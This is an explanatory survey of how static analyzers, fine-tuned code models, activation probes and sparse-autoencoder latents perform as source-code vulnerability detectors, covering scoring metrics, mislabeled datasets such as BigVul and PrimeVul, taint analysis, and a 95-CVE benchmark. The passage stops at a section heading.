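# Sparse autoencoder latents, linear probes, fine-tuned classifiers and static analyzers as vulnerability detectors

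## Four kinds of detector and how they are scored

Vulnerability detection is the search for flaws in source code that an attacker could exploit. Programmers have long automated part of this search with static analyzers, which check source code against known patterns of error without running it. Machine-learning classifiers came next, followed by large language models, which can assess a piece of code when prompted. A newer approach uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing code, instead of its written answer. If the activations differ between secure and insecure code, a small classifier may be able to detect the difference.

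Most of this research works on one function at a time. *SAGE* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as predicting a label y from a piece of source code x, where y is 1 if the code is vulnerable and 0 if it is safe. Most detectors produce a score and label the function vulnerable if the score passes a threshold, often 0.5.

A bug is a defect that makes a program behave in a way its programmers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or take over a machine. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) opens with buffer overflows and SQL injections, which are vulnerabilities, but tests on datasets of general bugs. One of its examples is a Java method that builds a database address and adds a slash even when no database name follows. The address may be malformed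 as a result, but that is not in itself a vulnerability.

A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogued type of flaw, such as SQL injection. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a single disclosed vulnerability in one product, catalogued with one or more CWE labels.

### One function, four detectors

Take a short C function, invented for the purpose:

```c
void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len) {
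    memcpy(u->name, src, len);   /* u->name has room for 32 bytes */
    u->name[len] = '\0';
}
```

The function copies `len` bytes into a field with room for 32. If an attacker controls `len` and sets it to 200, the copy overwrites whatever follows the field in memory. The CWE catalogue lists this as CWE-787, an out-of-bounds write. Adding a length check before the copy fixes it: `if (len >= sizeof(u->name)) return;`.

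**A static analyzer** applies rules to code. The crudest rule flags every call to `memcpy`, including the one in the repaired function. A data-flow rule follows `len` from the function's parameters to the copy and raises an alarm only if `len` is never compared with the size of the field along the way. That alarm may still be false, because the code that calls `set_name` may already check the length. Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder are static analyzers, and *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) runs all three on C and C++ functions.

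**A fine-tuned classifier** starts as a language model that has already learned patterns in code from a large body of text. Researchers then train it on many labeled functions, adjusting the model's weights until its predictions match the labels. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, did this with five open models of 60 million to 7 billion parameters. Their dataset, PrimeVul, has 5,574 vulnerable and 178,853 benign C and C++ functions for training. Each label applies to a whole function and doesn't mark the `memcpy` line, so the classifier may learn to detect the missing length check or anything else that correlates with the label in the training data, such as the naming habits of one careless project.

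**A linear probe** leaves the language model as it is. The model splits `set_name` into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, that every layer reads and adds to; researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The probe takes one such vector h and computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

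Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Logistic regression on labelled functions finds w and b. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and p rises as h moves along it. *LPASS* (2025), an early application to vulnerability detection, describes the usual arrangement as one probe after each layer, which indicates where in the model the information is.

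Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) argue for a simple probe in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, a study of C code that shares some authors with the Java study. They argue that a good score from a complex probe is ambiguous, because the probe might have combined many weak, scattered signals into an answer that the model itself does not represent directly. A linear probe can do little of that, so its success is better evidence about the model, but its failure shows only the lack of a linear signal.

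The probe takes one vector, but a function has one for each token, so the studies reduce them to one by pooling, which they do in different ways. Shan and colleagues use the last token's vector because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only that vector can draw on the whole function. Mean pooling averages over all tokens, so in a function of 50 tokens, a signal present only at `memcpy` is divided by 50. Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension across all tokens. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, tried last-token, mean, max and sliding-window max pooling on five models, and cross-validation picked max for four of them and the sliding window for the fifth. Lbath and Amini train the pooling too, using eight attention heads that learn how much weight to give each token. Their probe has 0.57 million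 parameters and is no longer strictly linear.

**A classifier on SAE latents** adds a step between the activations and the prediction. The individual numbers in h seldom mean anything a person could name. One hypothesis is that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and fit in more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to recover those directions by rewriting each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent (many papers write "feature"), and its weight measures how strongly it is active on a given token.

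Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a report from the AI company Anthropic on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, give the standard form. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the strength of each latent i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

where eᵢ and aᵢ are learned and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the active latents:

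x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction belonging to latent i and c is a constant vector. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which drives most latents to zero on any one token, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty multiplies fᵢ by the length of dᵢ because the network could otherwise reduce it by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢ long.

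Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The unexplained variance is a possible weakness of any detector built on latents, because it may contain a faint signal that a probe on the raw activations can still detect. Shan and colleagues also worry about the penalty on the size of latent activations, because it shrinks every latent, including weak ones that might matter for security. They instead penalize the number of active latents and use a JumpReLU SAE, which passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

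The hope that latents could serve as vulnerability detectors goes back to Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found latents that were active on bugs and exceptions, discussions of backdoors, and security vulnerabilities. To help find the vulnerability latent, they fitted a linear classifier to latent activity on secure and vulnerable code. When they forced this latent to five times its observed maximum, the model wrote a buffer overflow, but they cautioned that their work did not show that such latents are useful for safety.

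The ideal latent for `set_name` would activate on `memcpy` when no length check precedes it and would not activate after the repair. A classifier could use that latent, and a reviewer could look up what else activates it. But the standard loss trains the SAE to reconstruct activations and uses no labels, so the SAE may or may not learn such a latent.

The dictionaries are also far larger than the labelled datasets. The SAEs in the Java study have 24,576 latents per layer for the model GPT-2 Small and 16,384 for Gemma 2B, against at most a few hundred training pairs of buggy and patched functions. Researchers therefore keep only the k latents that look most informative on the training data, a step called top-k selection. Melo and colleagues, in the Java study, rank latent j by its average absolute change within a pair:

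Δⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ | fⱼ(buggyₙ) − fⱼ(patchedₙ) |

and hand the winners to a random forest, a vote among many decision trees. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, who work on general text, average first and take the absolute value afterwards:

| mean of fⱼ over positive examples − mean of fⱼ over negative examples |

and then fit a logistic regression, mostly with k = 16 or k = 128. The order of the two operations has consequences. Suppose a latent is one unit higher on the buggy version in half of the pairs and one unit lower in the other half. The Java rule gives it a Δ of 1 and may well select it, while the rule of Kantamneni and colleagues gives it 0. The Java rule thus favours latents that react to edits in general, including latents that by themselves give no hint as to which version has the bug.

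Several studies compare these detectors with asking the language model whether the function is vulnerable, which needs no training. Wiryadi records both the word the model writes and the probability it gives to "yes" against "no". Only the probability is fine-grained enough to rank two similar functions.

### Pairs of functions from security fixes

Labels for real code come mostly from its revision history. Developers fix a vulnerability in a commit, and public databases link many of these commits to a CVE. Dataset builders label the old version of each changed function vulnerable and the new version safe, and the two versions form a pair. This assumes that the commit changed only vulnerable functions. That is often false, so label errors are common in some widely used datasets. Ding and colleagues collected 5,480 pairs for PrimeVul and kept only those whose two versions share at least 80%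 of their text.

Each pair is a controlled comparison because both versions share a project, author, purpose and most of their wording, and only the patch differs. A detector that has learned to flag all networking code will give both versions of a networking function nearly the same score, which shows that it is not responding to the vulnerability. Training on one version and testing on the other would leak most of the test code into training, so the C study by Melo and colleagues keeps both versions on the same side of every split.

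Given `set_name` and its repaired version, a detector can flag only the old version, only the new one, both, or neither. The pair-correct rate is the share of pairs for which it flags only the old version. A detector that flags at random will get some pairs right, and *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) compares pair results with a null model that flags at random at a fixed rate.

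Within-pair ranking accuracy, a more lenient measure, is the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version gets the higher score, with chance at 50%. Wiryadi calls it the paired win-rate, and Melo and colleagues call it per-pair alignment. A detector that gives `set_name` 0.81 and its repaired version 0.79 ranks the pair correctly, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags both. A detector can therefore rank pairs well and still have a poor pair-correct rate. Someone checking new code also has no repaired version to compare it with.

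### Precision, recall and the rest

Suppose a detector examines 100 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, with these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 12 true positives (TP) | 8 false negatives (FN) |
| Safe | 16 false positives (FP) | 64 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four counts:

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.76 |
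| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all | 0.28 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.43 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2 | 0.70 |
| MCC | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0.36 |

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of vulnerabilities it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

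Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. A detector that labeled all 100 functions safe would score 0.80 here, better than the one in the table. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which one function in a hundred is vulnerable and a detector that flags nothing is 99% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving each class half the weight. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts and ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing.

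Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common vulnerabilities are in the test set. With a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.20, the detector above has a precision of 0.75 on a set made of pairs, where half the functions are vulnerable. In PrimeVul as a whole, about 3% are vulnerable, and at the same rates its precision would fall to roughly 0.08, or eleven false alarms for every real vulnerability it flags. F1 would fall too. Ding and colleagues object that F1 hides how many false alarms there are, and they propose a stricter score, the share of vulnerabilities a detector misses when its threshold is set to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions.

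AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. The 20 vulnerable and 80 safe functions form 1,600 combinations of one vulnerable and one safe function, and AUROC is the share in which the vulnerable one has the higher score, with ties counting half. If the vulnerable one scores higher in 1,200 combinations, with no ties, AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give about 0.5. A detector that answers only yes or no produces many ties, and its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. Within-pair ranking is computed the same way, but compares each vulnerable function only with its own repaired version. It may be near perfect while AUROC barely exceeds 0.5 if scores vary widely from one function to the next and each repair lowers the score only a little.

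### The F1 of flagging everything

Let b be the share of vulnerable functions in a test set. A detector that flags every function misses nothing, so its recall is 1, and its precision is simply b. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2 · b · 1 / (b + 1) = 2b / (1 + b).

On a set made of pairs, b is 0.5 and F1 is 1 / 1.5, or 0.667. A detector that has learned nothing can reach this F1 on any balanced set.

The same holds for a detector that flags a random share r of the functions. Its expected F1 is about 2br / (b + r), which always grows with r, while its balanced accuracy stays at 0.5. On a balanced set, its F1 is 0.50 when it flags half of the functions, 0.60 at three quarters and 0.667 when it flags them all. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when a classifier has no information, calling every example positive maximizes expected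 F1. Tuning a weak detector for F1 therefore pushes it towards flagging everything.

On balanced data, a detector that flags every function has an F1 of 0.667. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on agent-like detectors, calculates this for PrimeVul's 435 test pairs and reports false positive rates because such a detector's rate is 100%. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026), also on agent-like detectors, uses accuracy as its main measure, which is sound on balanced data. The 0.667 baseline does not apply to PrimeVul's full test set, where fewer than 3% of functions are vulnerable and flagging everything gives an F1 of only 0.05.

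Several published results are close to these values. The best detector in the Java study has an F1 of 0.67 on HumanEval, one of its three datasets, which is not enough to tell whether it did more than flag everything. On Devign, an older C dataset in which 47.9% of functions are labeled vulnerable, flagging every function gives an F1 of 0.648; *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) lists 0.679 as the best F1 in the literature. Lbath and Amini tested VulTriage, which queries a language model several times per function, on PrimeVul's test pairs. With one of the three models they tried, its accuracy was 53.6% and its false positive rate was 75.6%. These imply a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.64, while flagging the same share of functions at random would have scored 0.61.

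## How fine-tuned classifiers and static analyzers do on real vulnerabilities

BigVul is a dataset of about 189,000 C and C++ functions, 6% of them labeled vulnerable, drawn from open-source security fixes that have a CVE number. For several years it was a standard test for fine-tuned classifiers. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* surveys 81 papers from 2020 to 2024, 36 of which used BigVul, and the best F1 among them was 96%. In 2024, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on BigVul and measured an F1 of 68% on BigVul's test set. The same classifier had an F1 of 3% on PrimeVul, a dataset they built to correct BigVul's faults.

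### The fall from 68% to 3%

Ding and colleagues tested five open models in three ways: trained and tested on BigVul, trained on BigVul and tested on PrimeVul, and trained and tested on PrimeVul. The last column of the table gives results on their stricter measure, which caps the false positive rate at 0.5%, for the classifiers trained on PrimeVul.

| Model | Parameters | F1, BigVul to BigVul | F1, BigVul to PrimeVul | F1, PrimeVul to PrimeVul | Missed at 0.5% false positives |
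|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 60 million | 64.9% | 5.8% | 19.7% | 89.9% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 62.9% | 4.5% | 20.9% | 88.8% |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 65.5% | 1.9% | 21.4% | 89.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 7 billion | 68.3% | 3.1% | 18.1% | 89.6% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 7 billion | 67.3% | 1.9% | 19.6% | 91.5% |

The classifier that scored 3% was trained on BigVul's labels and tested on different data. When trained on PrimeVul itself, StarCoder2 reached 18%, which is still far below 68% but is a fairer estimate of what fine-tuning could do at the time. Flagging every function in PrimeVul's test set gives an F1 of about 5%, and four of the five classifiers trained on BigVul scored lower because they flagged almost nothing. StarCoder2 labeled both functions as not vulnerable in 98% of the test pairs.

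Size made little difference. CodeT5 had a higher F1 on PrimeVul than StarCoder2, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

The measure in the last column is the closest to practical use. On PrimeVul's test set, CodeBERT, the best of the five on this measure, would find about 78 of the 695 vulnerable functions and raise up to 126 false alarms on the 25,216 safe ones.

The results on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code are similar. Out of 564 test pairs (the later *AEGIS* paper counts 435), the classifiers trained on PrimeVul labeled between 6 and 17 correctly, depending on the model. They reversed between 4 and 11, clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the repaired one. CodeT5 reversed more pairs than it labeled correctly.

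Ding and colleagues then tried to improve UniXcoder by using contrastive learning to push apart its internal representations of vulnerable and safe functions. F1 rose from 21.4% to 24.5%, but the share of vulnerabilities missed at the strict threshold also rose, from 89.2% to 90.5%. The new classifier flagged more functions overall, including both versions in 16% of pairs, up from 12%. F1 is a poor guide for weak detectors because flagging more functions can raise it.

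All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do after fine-tuning. The pairs are still hard for newer models, though. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* reports pair-correct rates of 0.07 to 0.18 on 200 PrimeVul pairs for seven prompted models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2. The same study includes seven open models that their makers had tuned for security work, but this training did not help them either. On a larger mixed set of pairs, their share of correct pairs minus their share of reversed pairs was between −0.03 and +0.04, where blind guessing gives zero. These models write their verdicts as text, so they are not strictly fine-tuned classifiers.

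### Labels, duplicates and dates

PrimeVul takes its raw data from BigVul and three similar datasets, but it uses different methods to label functions, remove duplicates and split the data into training and test sets.

BigVul follows the usual rule and labels a function vulnerable if a security fix changed it. This mislabels functions that had no flaw but that the fix also changed. For example, if a programmer fixes a buffer overflow by giving the function a new parameter for the buffer's size, every function that calls it must change to pass the size, and BigVul labels them all vulnerable. Other fixes include unrelated changes to functions that had no flaw, such as new comments or spacing, and BigVul labels those functions vulnerable too.

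Ding and colleagues label a function in PrimeVul as vulnerable only if it passes one of two tests. The first is that the fix changed no other function. The second is that the CVE's description in the US National Vulnerability Database names the function, or names its file and the fix changed no other function in that file. This left 6,968 vulnerable functions from 755 projects, covering 140 CWEs. The first test probably favours vulnerabilities with a simple, local repair, so PrimeVul may under-represent flaws that spread over several functions.

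Three studies have checked by hand how many of the functions labeled vulnerable really are. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) examined 70 samples from each dataset, *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* examined 100, and Ding and colleagues examined 50.

| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
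| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% |
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% |
| DiverseVul | – | 65% | 60% |
| D2A | 29% | – | – |
| PrimeVul | – | – | 86% and 92% |

PrimeVul has two figures, one for each of its labeling tests. Ding and colleagues took their numbers for BigVul and DiverseVul from an earlier study. The D2A dataset labels code vulnerable if a static analyzer gave a warning before a bug fix but not after it.

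Croft and colleagues report that 20 to 71% of vulnerability labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Estimates of the share of correct labels in Devign range from 24% to 80%, partly because the teams used different standards. Croft and colleagues asked only whether the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw, and counted doubtful cases as correct. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* counts a function as vulnerable only if the function itself is the source of the flaw. The samples are also small, so each figure is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. Still, all three teams found that many labels in BigVul and Devign are wrong.

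Devign's makers searched commit messages for security-related keywords, then had people check the matching commits by hand. A message that contains the word "memory" may have nothing to do with unsafe memory access. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* attributes more than half of Devign's wrong labels to commits that fixed no vulnerability, and D2A has the same problem.

Croft and colleagues also measured how wrong labels affect a classifier. They trained LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT, and tested it on the functions they had checked by hand. The datasets label all of these functions vulnerable, so precision under the original labels is 100% by construction. Under the corrected labels, it fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A. The shares of wrong labels in these samples were 20%, 46% and 71%, so LineVul flagged mislabeled functions at least as readily as vulnerable ones. It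 had learned to predict what BigVul's labeling rule would select, which is only loosely related to whether a function is vulnerable.

Duplicate functions can also inflate a score, because a model may be tested on a function it memorized in training. Ding and colleagues found exact copies in the training data for 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes, a similar dataset. For PrimeVul, they removed spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function, computed a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) and kept only one function per hash. No vulnerable function in PrimeVul's test set has an exact copy in the training set.

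Duplicates affect scores more on some datasets than on others. In D2A, each distinct function has 57 near-copies on average. When Croft and colleagues removed the test functions with near-copies in the training set, LineVul's MCC fell from 0.77 to 0.14, and its recall from 63% to 5%. On BigVul, removing them lowered the MCC only from 0.830 to 0.829, so near-copies can't explain the high scores there.

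The third change is to split the data by commit date. Ding and colleagues train on the oldest 80% of PrimeVul, tune on the next 10% and test on the newest 10%, keeping each commit within one set. A random split may separate the two versions of a function, or several functions that one commit repaired in the same way, so that the training data reveals test answers. Splitting by date also resembles real use, where a detector trained on past code has to judge new code.

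Ding and colleagues made all of these changes at once, and vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul than in BigVul, which lowers F1 by itself. Their results therefore don't show how much of the drop in F1 each change caused.

### Functions that are vulnerable only in context

Even with better labels, a single function may not contain enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable. For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, two security researchers read 300 functions labeled vulnerable, 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, together with the patches and CVE reports. They confirmed 151 as vulnerable and judged that none of these vulnerabilities could have been established from the function's code alone.

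One example is a function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, that divides by its parameter `num_splits` and crashes if the value is zero. The code that calls the function determines whether the value can be zero, and may already rule it out. In each dataset, 40 to 47% of the confirmed vulnerabilities depended on the function's arguments in this way. Another 43 to 52% depended on other functions it calls. The rest depended on global settings, type declarations or the system the program runs on.

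In a reverse test, the researchers took 90 functions labeled safe and tried to invent surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82.

Under this strict standard, the `set_name` function from the earlier example would also be undecidable, since its callers might check the length, yet most reviewers would want a warning about it. A detector that receives a single function can still estimate how likely it is to be vulnerable, which may help in deciding what to read first, but it can't be right every time. This limit applies equally to linear probes and classifiers on SAE latents, because they too receive one function at a time. Pairs reduce the problem somewhat because both versions usually have the same callers. A detector that responds to a missing check could therefore rank them correctly even if it can't determine whether the callers make the check unnecessary.

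That study didn't include PrimeVul, but PrimeVul consists of the same kind of code, and Ding and colleagues themselves recommend giving models more context than one function.

### Word counts and code metrics as detectors

If the functions contain too little information, something else must explain an F1 of 96% on BigVul. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* tested one explanation by training a gradient boosting classifier, an ensemble of small decision trees, only on the number of times each word occurs in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

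A classifier using only word counts had an F1 of 86% on BigVul. That is well above the 68% that Ding and colleagues measured for StarCoder2, but the two teams prepared the data separately. Word counts don't record the order of statements or the flow of data, so a classifier can score well on BigVul without analyzing what the code does. On Devign, word counts gave an accuracy of 63%, compared with 68% for the best published method and 52% for calling every function safe. On DiverseVul, word counts had an F1 of 11%, about what flagging every function would give, while a fine-tuned CodeT5 had 48%. CodeT5 had therefore learned something from DiverseVul that word counts don't capture, though not necessarily how to recognize vulnerabilities.

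Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on PrimeVul in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*. Their baseline uses 23 code metrics, simple measurements computed from a function's syntax. Twelve describe complexity, such as the number of loops, parameters, local variables and return statements. Five count habits that often accompany poor code, such as `goto` statements and ignored return values. Three count memory operations, and three describe the size and shape of the syntax tree. An automated search chose and combined ordinary classifiers that take these 23 numbers as input.

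| Detector | Parameters | F1 on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 125 million | 20.7% |
| 23 code metrics | 7 million | 20.3% |
| PDBERT, fine-tuned | 125 million | 19.5% |
| CodeGen2.5, fine-tuned | 7 billion | 18.6% |
| LineVul, fine-tuned | 125 million | 18.5% |
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned | 7 billion | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | not disclosed | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | – | 4.4% |

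The code metrics did about as well as the best fine-tuned model, and a classifier that used only one metric reached over 90% of the language models' performance. The language models probably already used the same information as the metrics, because Weissberg and colleagues found that adding the metrics to the models brought no improvement. When they altered a function so that a metric changed, the models' predictions also tended to shift by a corresponding amount. The similar F1 scores alone would not show this overlap, since the two kinds of detector could have found different vulnerabilities.

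The `set_name` function shows why such a detector fails on pairs. The vulnerable version has no branches or return statements, and the length check added in the repair introduces one of each. If a classifier has learned that more complex functions are more often vulnerable, it will score the repaired version higher. Large functions may well contain more vulnerabilities, so the metrics can help somewhat in choosing which functions to inspect, but they don't show whether a particular check is missing.

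An SAE latent that is mostly active in long functions with many pointers might do as well on PrimeVul as a fine-tuned model without representing anything about security. Comparing the latent with function length and other code metrics would reveal this.

### Taint analysis of an SQL injection

Static analyzers need no labeled examples, so wrong labels don't affect them. They depend on rules instead. For vulnerabilities such as SQL injection, the main technique is taint analysis, which traces data that an attacker controls through the program. Take a short Python function that looks up a user in a database:

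```python
def find_user(request, db):
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

If a visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, the query ends in `WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`. The second condition is always true, so the database returns every user. A taint analysis finds this vulnerability in four steps.

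1. **Source.** The analyzer has a list of expressions that may contain data from outside the program. `request.args`, which holds the values in a web request, is on the list. The analyzer marks `name` as tainted.
2. **Propagation.** It follows the data through assignments and operations. Joining a tainted string to other text produces a tainted string, so `query` is tainted as well. If the data passes through another function, the analyzer has to examine that function too or use a summary of what it does.
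3. **Sanitizer.** A second list contains operations that make data safe for a particular use. Converting the value to a whole number with `int()` would remove the taint, because a number can't contain SQL commands. There is no sanitizer between the second line and the fourth.
4. **Sink.** A third list contains the places where tainted data does harm. The first argument of `db.execute` is one of them, because the database runs it as a command. Tainted data has reached a sink, so the analyzer raises an alert.

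The alert usually gives the rule, the CWE (here CWE-89), the file and line, and the path from source to sink, which a reviewer can check step by step. A fine-tuned classifier would give only a score for the whole function.

The usual fix is `db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`. The query text is now a constant, and the name is passed separately as a value, which the database never runs as a command. No tainted data reaches the first argument, so the alert disappears. Taint analysis therefore distinguishes a vulnerable function from its repaired version when its rules fit the code. The fine-tuned classifiers hardly ever made this distinction on PrimeVul.

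The analyzer's rules often don't fit the code it checks. If the programmers call the database through their own function, `run_sql`, in a library whose code the analyzer doesn't have, it raises no alert unless someone adds `run_sql` to the list of sinks. It may also fail to mark data as tainted when the data arrives through an unusual web framework. Some vulnerabilities involve no dangerous flow of data, so taint analysis has nothing to trace. For example, if `find_user` should be open only to administrators but lacks that check, the repaired version above has the same flaw as the original.

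False alarms have similar causes. If the function first compares `name` with a fixed list of permitted names and stops when there is no match, the attack is impossible, but an analyzer with no rule for this kind of check will still raise the alert. An analyzer that works on one function at a time can also raise false alarms because it misses checks made by the calling code. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* describes several remedies from research on static analysis. For example, programmers can state in an annotation what a function may assume about its inputs, or the analyzer can report only bugs that occur whatever the caller does. In practice, the person who reads the alerts usually has to decide which ones are real.

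### What static analyzers miss and over-report

A 2022 study by Stephan Lipp, Sebastian Banescu and Alexander Pretschner is often cited for how much C analyzers miss. Its main result, according to Vlcek's *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code*, is that the analyzers missed between 47% and 80% of vulnerabilities with a CVE number. Vlcek writes that the same tools score near 95% on artificial test programs. The gap resembles the one between BigVul and PrimeVul. Artificial programs tend to contain the textbook form of each flaw, which is also the form people write rules for.

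A tool can score high on artificial programs and still raise false alarms. CASTLE, a 2025 benchmark, tests static analyzers and language models on small programs handwritten for the benchmark. Wiryadi cites it as evidence that static analyzers have a high false positive rate even on these programs.

D2A labels code from real projects using only static analyzer warnings that disappeared after a bug fix. Croft and colleagues read these warnings and found that 71% of the resulting labels were wrong, even though the filter should have removed many false alarms. More than 97% of the warnings in D2A belong to the analyzer's least reliable class, so a team that looked only at high-confidence warnings would probably see a lower error rate.

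Static analyzers raise so many false alarms that tools are needed to sort their alerts. *SastBench* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) tests AI agents that receive an analyzer's alert and decide whether it is real. (SAST stands for static application security testing, the industry's name for this kind of analysis.) The benchmark takes its real vulnerabilities from CVEs and its false alarms from filtered static analyzer findings, which Feiglin and Dar treat as approximately all false. This is reasonable only if real vulnerabilities are rare among the filtered findings.

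Results for Java are thinner.

### A test on 95 CVEs

Vlcek also reports a recent comparison on 95 real CVEs, in which Snyk Code, the best static analyzer tested, found 12.1% and the best of several small language models found 68%. He wrote it for the website of AISLE, a company that sells an AI vulnerability scanner.

The study behind the post is *HoF-Bench* (2026), by Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, who all worked for AISLE or had ties to it. The 95 CVEs come from eight open-source projects. Four of the projects are written in C (OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server), and the others are PHP and JavaScript web applications. AISLE's own system had found all 95 vulnerabilities.

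Simecek and colleagues built a simple scanner and ran it with ten language models, none of them among the largest available. For each CVE, the scanner received one to seven source files, including the vulnerable one, with a median total of 911 lines. A model read the files and reported up to five possible vulnerabilities, then reviewed each report three times before deciding whether to keep it. A larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, compared the remaining reports with the CVE. A report counted only if it matched the CVE's code path, cause, attack conditions and consequences. GPT-5.6 luna, a small model from OpenAI, found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities (68%).

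That total combines four runs. On average, a single run found about two thirds of what the same model found in four. Mixing models worked better than repeating one. Twelve runs divided among three cheap models found 70 CVEs for $66, while four runs of GPT-5.6 luna cost $128. Simecek and colleagues deliberately left out the strongest models, so the 68% isn't an upper limit for language models.

The figure of 12.1% has much weaker support. Simecek and colleagues say that others could run a static analyzer on the benchmark, but their July 2026 paper contains no results for one. Vlcek gives no details of the settings, the rules or the method for matching alerts to CVEs. Also, 12.1% of 95 CVEs is 11.5, which is not a whole number, so the figure may be an average over several runs or refer to part of the set.

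The choice of CVEs also favours language models. A system based on language models had already found every vulnerability in the test, so the set excludes any that only a static analyzer would catch. The flaws had also survived years of static analysis. Curl's developers, for example, run Coverity and CodeQL continuously and have presumably fixed most of what those tools can find. An analyzer's low score on such code therefore indicates how little more it can find there. The 20 to 53% implied by the 2022 study of C analyzers is a better guide to the share of all vulnerabilities an analyzer can find. The CVEs are also public, so the language models' training data may include some of them.

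The benchmark can't measure false alarms, because every task contains a known vulnerability and nobody checked the reports that didn't match it. After removing duplicates, Simecek and colleagues count 3.4 to 4.1 reports for each CVE found, depending on whether the scanner first summarized the code. Some of the unmatched reports may describe other real flaws.

Results differed sharply by programming language. The table gives the share of CVEs found in four runs with the summary step.

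| Language | CVEs | Median model | Best model | Found by no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The difference between JavaScript and C persists for vulnerabilities of the same kind. Among the 37 that concern logins and permissions, an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript case, but only 3.0 found each C case. Simecek and colleagues suspect that in the web applications, the point where untrusted data enters is usually visible in the files the model receives. In the C projects, a flaw often depends on values set by many earlier function calls, so the evidence may lie outside those files. The scanner received whole files and could search the rest of the project for callers and existing checks, whereas the fine-tuned classifiers on PrimeVul, also tested on C, received a single function.

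## Sparse latents and random forests on Java bugs

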